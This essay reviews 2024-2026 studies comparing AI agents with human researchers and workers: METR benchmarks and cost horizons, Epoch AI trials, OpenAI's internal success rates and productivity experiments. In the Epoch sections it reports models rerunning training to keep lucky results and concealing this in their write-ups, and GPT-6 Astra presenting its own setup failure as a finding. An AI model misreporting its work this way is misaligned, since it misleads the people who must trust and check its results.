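*RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, is an early comparison of this kind, published by METR in 2024. It collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts at seven machine learning research problems. Each problem comes with a starting solution, a machine with one to six Nvidia H100 chips, and a way to score new solutions. One problem is to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on the chip.

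The agents ran on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 they scored twice as high as the best agent. The 32-hour result takes the best of several separate attempts adding up to 32 hours, which for the experts means four people with eight hours each. One expert with 32 hours might have done better, since each of the four had to start from scratch, or worse, since four people bring more ideas.

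The agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. Most of their attempts scored close to zero, but only the best one counted. On the kernel problem, both models found solutions that beat those of all nine experts who tried it.

Later models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, have caught up with experts given eight hours on at least some of these problems. Success on them apparently also lengthened Opus 4.5's time horizon, which *How to game the METR plot* attributes to luck or overfitting. A pass in METR's suite means only that the agent matched the average eight-hour score, so it doesn't show where the two curves now cross. According to METR (2026), the system card for Opus 5 compares the model with scores people reached after a set time, such as 8 or 40 hours.

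### METR's expenditure horizon

Hours are an awkward unit for comparing people with agents, which work faster and can use a lot of computing power. In July, METR (2026) proposed comparing them by cost instead. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and a human achieve the same improvement for the same money. With less money the agent is the better choice, and with more money the human is. The formula is

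expenditure horizon = sup {x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)},

where s_A(x) and s_H(x) are the scores that the agent and the human reach by spending x dollars. The "sup" picks out the largest budget at which the agent still matches the human. An agent that was ahead at every budget would have no finite expenditure horizon.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR (2026) had said in April that such contests are useful because their long history gives a rough idea of how much human effort progress takes.

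To estimate the human curve, METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who had spent about 142 hours on six records that together improved the time by 9.8%. That is 14.5 hours of work per 1% improvement. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every record, and scaled up its estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. METR settled on about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

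Six models then worked alone for up to five days each, with 32 chips and up to $10,000 for tokens and experiments. They started from the March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Because training times vary randomly, METR reran each reported improvement at least 40 times. The gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared in the reruns, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

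Opus 4.8 had the longest. A person with $3,300 would improve the time by 3,300/2,500 = 1.32%, so Opus 4.8 must have gained about the same for that amount. METR repeated the calculation with a lower and a higher human cost, and the same division gives two more points on each agent's curve.

| Assumed human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: gain | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
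| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

Between $120 and $3,300, Opus 4.8 gained 1% for roughly every $2,650, almost the same as the assumed human rate. When two curves are nearly parallel, a small error in either can move the crossing a long way, which is why the horizon is so sensitive to the human cost. After $3,300 the agent's curve is almost flat. At $14,400 it had gained only another 0.12 points, while a person at the middle rate would have reached 5.8%. (The $14,400 is above the planned budget, so METR may have assumed that the curve stayed flat.)

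METR explains the flattening by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. An agent can reach only the low ones, and a second run mostly finds the same ones as the first, while a person is slower but can reach higher.

A customer can save more by stopping an agent before it reaches its expenditure horizon. Suppose an agent gains 0.8% for its first $500 and reaches 1.2% at $3,000, while a person would need $2,000 for 0.8% and $3,000 for 1.2%. The agent's horizon is $3,000, and running it that far saves nothing because a person would reach the same result for the same money. Stopping the agent at $500 and then paying people to continue saves $1,500.

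### How reliable the $3,300 is

The human cost is the weakest part of the estimate and is probably too low, because it leaves out most of the time people spend thinking about ideas in general. For one contributor, METR gives this time as several days a year in its main text but about 500 hours in an appendix. Spread over that person's 18 records, 500 hours would add about 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours per record that the two contributors reported. If the true human cost were twice METR's figure, Opus 4.8's horizon would be around $7,000.

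The agents' costs also include computing power, while the human rate covers only labour. Counting computing power would add little to the human cost, because the two contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records. The agents used computing power much more wastefully, and experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR expects a better scaffold would make the same improvements cheaper but wouldn't lead to much larger ones.

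Some of the improvements wouldn't be useful in practice. The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and would have accepted about 70% of them. Those changes account for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rejected changes, such as freezing part of the model just before the finish, only worked for this exact loss target. The maintainer described most of the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", but liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads data.

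METR tested agents working alone, but researchers usually work with them, and a good combination could do better than either alone. The Decoder notes that the test also left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, which were all available soon afterwards.

Fable 5 at least seems less dependent on small adjustments. In a similar contest to train an image classifier, it improved on a strong existing solution when Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't, according to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*. But when the company Prime Intellect ran Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a research task without internet access, it found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs. The best solutions combined ingredients similar to those in published work. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose and how well they interpreted noisy results.

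### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested invention more directly in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a task in which models had to develop a new method for the training that follows pretraining. Their methods were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-developed method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had been exposed to the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 chip-hours, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access.

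GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. Its method also made training much slower, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for that. Even this small improvement seems to have come from copying methods already available to the model. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had rerun nearly identical training many times and kept the luckiest results. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If random variation has a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score on average about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all, so a person had to check the work before anyone could use it.

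GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither matched its results. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without citing the paper. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but abandoned it after several bad results. The difficulty therefore seems to lie in carrying out an idea as well as in finding one.

The comparison sets a high bar for the models, because SDPO is a published success and most ideas that researchers try don't work. An ordinary expert with 3,000 chip-hours might well have failed too. Owen and Bye don't estimate how much human time SDPO took, so the test can't show whether experts or models would gain more from the same budget. It does show that these two models couldn't reliably produce a result of this quality for a few thousand dollars, at least on this problem.

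### Open-ended research

Epoch AI's models had a score to improve, but Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for tokens, and further credit for chips.

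The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the experiments were poorly motivated and the writing hard to follow, but they were impressed by the literature reviews and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. The agents also did all of the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed collaborators beforehand, and nine of the 11 who answered had expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve.

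The agents ran into trouble after coming up with their first ideas. They tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped the ambitious ones when the results were poor, and settled for weak negative findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The agents' AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats to the text.

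More money would probably not have helped, because both agents finished with more than half of their token budget unused. The researchers had also given them an extra day after they missed their target. One agent used much of that day for a nine-hour test of a new method, which failed.

The study doesn't show that people would have done better for the same price. At $150 an hour, $3,000 pays for 20 hours of a researcher's time, and the original papers took months. An expert with 20 hours would probably have produced nothing publishable either. But the expert would have made some progress and could have continued, while the agents had run out of useful things to do.

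Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, and saw nearly all the same failures. They haven't yet tested newer models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5.

### METR's judgement tasks

The models in METR's November update also did poorly at designing tests of AI ability and scoring philosophical arguments, two kinds of work that have no simple score. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, so the bar seems to be lower than usefulness. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on work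 like this to remain hard to establish. Part of the difficulty is that the grades depend on people's opinions, and a doubling time can't be calculated from a few grades such as "borderline".

### Where AI is ahead, and whether feedback explains it

In mathematics, models have solved problems that experts couldn't. An OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry in May 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro later took about 90 minutes to disprove a long-standing conjecture about a widely used statistical method, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly disproves a 30-year-old statistics conjecture in 90 minutes*.

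The older GPT-5.5 had failed on the statistics problem after about 20 hours with several agents. A new model can therefore reach results that its predecessor didn't reach with a much larger budget, as well as produce the same results for less money. This raises the agent's performance at every budget.

The usual explanation for this uneven record is that AI does best where a program can check the work quickly. Such checks help in training, because reinforcement learning depends on identifying which attempts succeeded, and they also help while the agent is working. If each attempt has a 2% chance of finding an improvement, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of finding at least one, and an automatic score can identify it. Without a score, someone has to pick it out from the failed attempts. METR cites an experiment in which generating more answers stopped helping after several hundred samples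 when the final answer was chosen by majority vote or another model's ratings.

That fits the kernel problem in RE-Bench, where the agents made many quick attempts and only the best one counted. It also fits the poor results on designing tests and writing papers.

But the NanoGPT contest also has an automatic score, and a training run takes less than two minutes. The agents still stopped making progress after about 1.5%. Noise may be one reason, because a single run can't show whether an improvement of a few tenths of a percent is real, and an agent that keeps the best score will often keep a lucky one. The models in Epoch AI's test even exploited this noise. The agents may also have lacked new ideas. Edgar Dobriban, the statistician who used GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, said that its solution combined known methods in an unusual way. The agents in the NanoGPT contest may already have made most of the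 gains they could by adjusting known methods.

Feedback also has to help the agent decide what to do next. The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues correctly told the agents that their papers weren't good enough, but the agents didn't find a better approach. At OpenAI, agents didn't always do better on tasks that were easier to check. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models, although code is usually easy to test.

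Fast feedback probably explains much of why agents do so well on small budgets, but it is a less convincing explanation of why their improvement slows as budgets grow. A proper test would give agents the same problem with and without an automatic score, which none of these studies did.

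## How agents do on real work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions, and a program can usually score the result. At work, people give agents whatever they need done, often explain it badly, and may not find out for weeks whether the result was right. An agent could therefore have a long time horizon on METR's tasks and still fail at many short office tasks. The most detailed data on this come from OpenAI, which has published how often agents succeed at the tasks its own researchers give them.

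### OpenAI's studies of its researchers

The first study, published in September 2026, covers January to July. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. It used an AI agent to classify the researchers' requests to coding agents as successes or failures, and grouped the requests by the estimated time a person would have needed. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and its chart of success rates omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

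Success rates generally rose over those months, but people still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

The November study runs to October and gives the share of tasks that agents completed on their own, according to OpenAI.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

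OpenAI warns that part of the rise may come from changes in the tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

The rates also vary widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. The rates for technical questions and for building environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

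| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running models | 25% |

For broader categories, TechRadar reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure, all between August and October. Agents seem to do best when they only have to tell someone something, and worst when their code has to work inside a large existing system. Some of the difference between categories may reflect task length, if researchers' questions tend to take less time than their coding jobs.

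The classifier can also be wrong. Researchers told OpenAI that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to fix. If the classifier missed some of these, the true success rates are lower than the published ones.

In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later its agents were finishing only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, because the definition allows for human direction and doesn't require the system to succeed most of the time. But the success rates are a better guide to what work a researcher can leave to an agent unsupervised.

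People also still supply most of the ideas. The researchers who worked on post-training and safety monitoring for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra credited people with every main idea they named, according to Infobae. Pretraining researchers for GPT-6.2 Astra said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said their main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

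Agents can still be very useful at these success rates. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam argues that such data contradict the time horizons people quote from benchmarks. He uses OpenAI's figures and a similar chart that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. He finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

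Naam converts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into an 80% time horizon, using the five-point rule of thumb. For OpenAI, this benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as the real-world horizon of 16 minutes, which works out to nearly nine hours. For Google, it is 41 times as long as the real-world horizon of 9 minutes, or about six hours. He also compares the data with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, and finds its original forecast more than 100 times too long.

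The gap doesn't depend much on the rule of thumb. Claude Mythos Preview, the last model on Naam's version of the METR chart, had an 80% horizon of 4 hours in early 2026, which is still 15 times as long as 16 minutes. The models OpenAI's researchers used in October were probably better.

OpenAI's two published success rates are enough for a rough version of the calculation. On METR's curve, the odds of success on a task of length t are

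p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β,

where h is the 50% horizon. In October the odds were 0.46/0.54 = 0.85 for tasks of two to four hours and 0.35/0.65 = 0.54 for tasks of four to eight. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the first group is 2 hours 50 minutes and the middle of the second is twice that. Doubling the length of a task therefore multiplied the odds by 0.63, which makes β about 0.66. The rest follows from the formula, and the same steps work for March.

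| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| β | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result matches Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck. He first raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools, so the unadjusted data must have given him a shorter horizon. The two methods probably differ on unadjusted data because OpenAI also has data on shorter tasks, while the calculation above uses only tasks of two hours or more and extends the curve down to 16 minutes.

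That makes the rough version very sensitive to small changes in success rates. If agents had succeeded on 32% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes. At 38%, it would be under 7 minutes, even though the agents would have done better. Data on short tasks should make Naam's own estimate more stable, but it still depends on how he adjusted the success rates.

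### Why the gap may be smaller than it looks

METR's task lengths are times for people who are new to the code. In METR's small experiment, such people took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. OpenAI describes its estimates only as the time a human would take. If it means one of its own researchers, a 16-minute task at OpenAI would take a newcomer between 80 minutes and almost five hours, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to between 2-fold and 7-fold. Naam acknowledges this difference, puts it at up to tenfold, and replies that the gaps are larger than that. Dividing the gaps by ten would leave them at about threefold and fourfold.

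It's unclear how much of this correction to apply, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what kind of person the estimates are for. The correction also matters less to an employer than to a forecaster. An employer wants to know how much of an experienced employee's time an agent can save, and if OpenAI's estimates are for insiders, 16 minutes is a more direct measure of that than METR's figure.

OpenAI's task lengths are also estimates, apparently made by the same AI classifier. Random errors put some long tasks in the short groups and some short tasks in the long ones. This makes success appear to depend less on length than it does, which flattens the curve and lowers the 80% horizon. If β were 1, as in March, and the 50% horizon were still 2 hours 13 minutes, the 80% horizon would double to 33 minutes.

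Another problem is how to count interventions. The November figures count a task as a success only if the agent completes it alone, and METR's tests also allow no help. But METR gives agents complete instructions, while a researcher may step in to add a missing detail or because the plan has changed. If over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still involved an intervention in October, as they did earlier in the year, an unaided success rate of 35% would imply an overall rate above 70%. The true overall rate is probably lower, since agents seem to need less help now, but a job that takes one reminder is much closer to a success than to a failure for the person who assigned it.

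Real work is also messier than METR's tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. At that rate, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on a METR task of average messiness (3.2) would succeed only 34% of the time on a task that scores 9, the paper's lowest estimate for a good research paper. With a curve like GPT-5's, making the task 13 times longer would cause the same drop. This extrapolates beyond METR's data, because none of its tasks was that messy, but it suggests that messiness could explain much of the gap.

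Messiness limits what agents can do at work, so Naam is right that people shouldn't treat a nine-hour benchmark horizon as the length of job they can safely hand over. His 33-fold and 41-fold ratios are less reliable, because it's unclear whose time OpenAI is estimating, and the task lengths he compares may be in different units.

### Whether the gap is growing

Naam also argues that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Google's chart covers only one period, so this claim depends on OpenAI's data alone. A fixed ratio between insiders' and newcomers' times can't explain the slower growth, because it would shorten every horizon by the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged.

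The rough calculation gives a similar result. From March to October, the 80% horizon rose only about 30%, from 13 to 16 minutes, while METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months implies almost fourfold growth over seven months. The difference is much smaller for the 50% horizon, which rose 2.6-fold. It doubled about every five months, close to METR's earlier estimate of 4.3 months for models since 2023.

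The 80% horizon barely moved because the agents improved more on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on two-to-four-hour ones, which flattened the curve. The 50% horizon is a safer measure of growth because it lies close to the task lengths OpenAI reported on. Still, the slow growth at 80% could be real. Agents may be getting better at finishing long jobs while still failing at short ones because they lack information that everyone in the office knows.

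Changes in which tasks people delegate make any growth rate doubtful. Suppose researchers have routine tasks and unusual ones, all of the same length. In March an agent completes 40% of the routine tasks and 10% of the unusual ones, and researchers delegate equal numbers of each, so its success rate is 25%. By October it completes 70% and 30%. Its success rate would be 50% with the same mix, 40% if three-quarters of the delegated tasks were now unusual, and 60% if three-quarters were routine.

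OpenAI found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks as the year went on, which suggests that the published rates understate how much the agents improved. But researchers also learn which requests fail and may stop making them, which would make the rates overstate the improvement. Giving each new model the same set of real tasks would separate improvements in the agents from changes in what researchers ask them to do.

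### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Part of the gap between agents' performance on benchmarks and on real work comes from different standards of success. An automated test checks whether code behaves correctly in the cases the test covers. The maintainers of a software project, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable, has its own documentation and tests, and will cause problems later.

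METR has asked maintainers to judge agents' code. In a 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of it was good enough to add to the projects without further work. In a larger 2026 study, maintainers reviewed code that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected about half of it, even after METR adjusted for the fact that maintainers sometimes reject good human code. The agents in that study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the rejection rate may be lower now.

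A horizon can depend heavily on who grades the work. If maintainers rejected half of the passing code at every task length, an agent would have to pass the tests every time to reach 50% acceptance, so almost no agent would have a 50% horizon. Rejections are presumably rarer for small fixes, where there is less to get wrong.

FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark by the coding company Cognition, tries to score work by the maintainer's standard. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest of the models compared in Anthropic's November announcement of it. The best models are therefore far ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was tested on different tasks, but they still fall short about half the time.

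### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own staff

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own employees' work, starting in early 2026, when senior researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over his job. The models failed every task. Claude Opus 4.5 had to analyse some data and write a publishable article about it. The article looked fine at first, but had so many problems with style and accuracy that Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*. Ho gave AI a 5% chance of doing this task well enough by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by around late 2028 or early 2029. He gave it a 10% chance by the end of 2026 of copying an article from Google Docs to Epoch's websites well enough, a task in which an agent had trouble with the footnotes.

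In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the work on each task against a list of requirements that a human employee's work would also have to meet, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch AI could safely automate the task (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

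A model that scores 65% may have done less than 65% of the useful work, because the requirements it meets may be the easy ones and a single bad mistake can make the rest worthless. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still put far too much into a chart, while a human designer made a simple one. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgment.

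Scores also have to get very close to 100% before people can stop checking the work. If a task has 20 independent requirements, a model that meets each one 65% of the time will almost never meet them all. To meet all 20 half the time, it would have to meet each one about 97% of the time.

Epoch AI repeated the trial in November with six newer models. None met its standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

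The trial is biased towards tasks that models fail. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks once models can do them, models will always fail the tasks that remain. The number of tasks removed may then measure progress better than the average score. The trial is also small and took place at one research organisation, where colleagues set the standard.

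### Longer projects and paid freelance work

The rate of fully acceptable work was just as low in two larger tests. One of them, AA-Briefcase by Artificial Analysis, has 91 tasks from projects that would take people weeks. Models must search through thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on just 3% of the tasks and cost over $31 per task. On 31 tasks, no model met even half of the requirements.

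The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that a paid professional has already completed, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps. Human judges decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. When the index came out, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026, Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, about double Opus 4.8's 8.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the sixfold increase since the index came out may come from the stronger scaffolds used with the newer models. The index also includes many visual projects, and agents have been much weaker at visual work than at text and code.

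These results are a few months old, and Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would probably do better on both. But better models can be harder to supervise. On AA-Briefcase, weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable work, which a manager would notice at once. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that a reader could catch only by combining several sources, so their work takes longer to check.

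In the earlier example of a four-hour programming job, increasing checking time from half an hour to two hours would raise Fable 5.2's break-even success rate from 14% to 52%.

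## Effects on the output of workers and firms

The earlier example of a four-hour programming job follows a general rule. For a worker who would have to do the job by hand if the agent failed, delegation pays when

a + i + k + (1 − p) · H < H,

where a is the price of running the agent, i and k are the costs of instructing it and checking its work, p is its chance of success, and H is the cost of doing the job by hand. This is the same as a + i + k < p · H.

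In that example, H was $600, checking took half an hour ($75), and the agent cost about $12 with cached input. The table adds an assumed 10 minutes ($25) for giving instructions and shows the expected cost of delegating, with two variations.

| | 50% reliable | 80% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| $12 agent, half an hour of checking | $412 | $232 |
| $120 agent, half an hour of checking | $520 | $340 |
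| $12 agent, two hours of checking | $637 | $457 |

An agent that costs ten times as much still saves money at both success rates, but two hours of checking eliminates the saving at the 50% success rate. Making the agent free would save only $12, about as much as cutting five minutes of checking.

In the first row, the job takes the worker an average of 2 hours 40 minutes at 50% reliability and 1 hour 28 minutes at 80%. Even if the agent never failed, the worker would still spend 40 minutes instructing it and checking its work, so they could finish this job at most six times as fast as they could alone.

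*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar formula, without instruction time, to professional tasks from 44 occupations. Experts took an average of 404 minutes per task. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast and produced better work than the expert 39% of the time, but checking its work took 109 minutes. The expected time was therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, so using GPT-5 made the expert only 1.12 times as fast. Delegating to the older GPT-4o took longer than doing the work by hand.

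That calculation is unfavourable to the model because it counts a draft as a failure unless it beats the expert's own work, and assumes that the expert redoes each failed draft from scratch. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates the opposite extreme, in which no draft needs repair and the speed-up is 404 / 113.5, or about 3.6-fold. Models have improved a lot since GPT-5, but a better model can't raise that limit much unless checking gets faster too.

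### Mistakes that get through

The formula also assumes that the worker notices every failure. Suppose the half-hour check catches only 90% of them. At 80% reliability, 2% of jobs then go out with a mistake, and delegating saves $380 per job before anyone pays for the damage. It is worthwhile as long as a missed mistake costs less than $380 / 0.02 = $19,000 on average. At 50% reliability, 5% of jobs go out with a mistake, and the limit drops to about $4,400. (Both figures assume that the worker would have made no mistakes alone.)

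The person who saves time by using AI is often not the one harmed by its mistakes. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers and employers separately because they can value success and effort differently. A worker judged mainly on speed has a reason to check the AI's work too little.

Better models may not reduce these mistakes much at first. In Lijo's model of checking, a worker who knows the agent's error rate checks less as the agent improves. The work gets faster, but about the same share of mistakes slips through until the agent is so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile. Nobody has yet confirmed this theoretical prediction in people.

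### METR's trials with developers

The best-known experiment on real programming work is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study of 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

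Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%. Screen recordings showed that they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, and reviewing the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

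Becker and colleagues think the setting contributed to the slowdown. The developers knew their code very well, and the projects were large and old, averaging more than a million lines. The result provides little evidence about people starting a new program or working on unfamiliar code.

The widely cited 19% estimate is also uncertain. Lijo reproduced it from the published data, but got an interval from just below zero to 42% with a statistical method he considers better suited to so few developers. The developers did each task only once, either with or without AI, so the data can't show how often AI helped. Lijo calculates that it could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

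METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, who worked on more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several agents at once found it difficult to say how long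 any one task had taken.

A trial can miss a large part of AI's effect if developers hold back some of their tasks. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 60% on the other half, and all the tasks take equally long by hand. The true saving is 35%, but if the developer withholds half of the tasks with the 60% saving, the trial measures 27%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some evidence that the effect differed between tasks. The average speed-up was 6%, but it was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

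METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models probably speed developers up. That seems likely, but the trial can't establish it, since both intervals are consistent with no effect. Agents have also improved a great deal since the trial began.

### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. Output meant the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go into the program. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

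Researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change didn't rise.

AI probably caused only part of the doubling. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the usage levels of April 2026. Developers gained about 12% when they first adopted AI, and the rest came as they used it more. The later gain is less certain because productive developers also tend to use more AI.

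Two other methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. AI very likely helped, but how much it helped is much less clear than the doubling itself.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was much larger in newer code (44%) than in code from before 2022 (12%, not statistically significant), which fits the slowdown that METR found on old projects.

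The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If AI raised output by a factor of 1.46, each additional pull request cost about $61 in tokens, equivalent to 24 minutes of an engineer's time at $150 an hour. This figure excludes the time developers and reviewers spent on the pull request.

Review became the bottleneck. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%.

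This makes the steady rate of reversals weaker evidence of quality, because people were examining less of the code. A reversal also requires someone to notice the fault and decide to undo the change, so the rate misses code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

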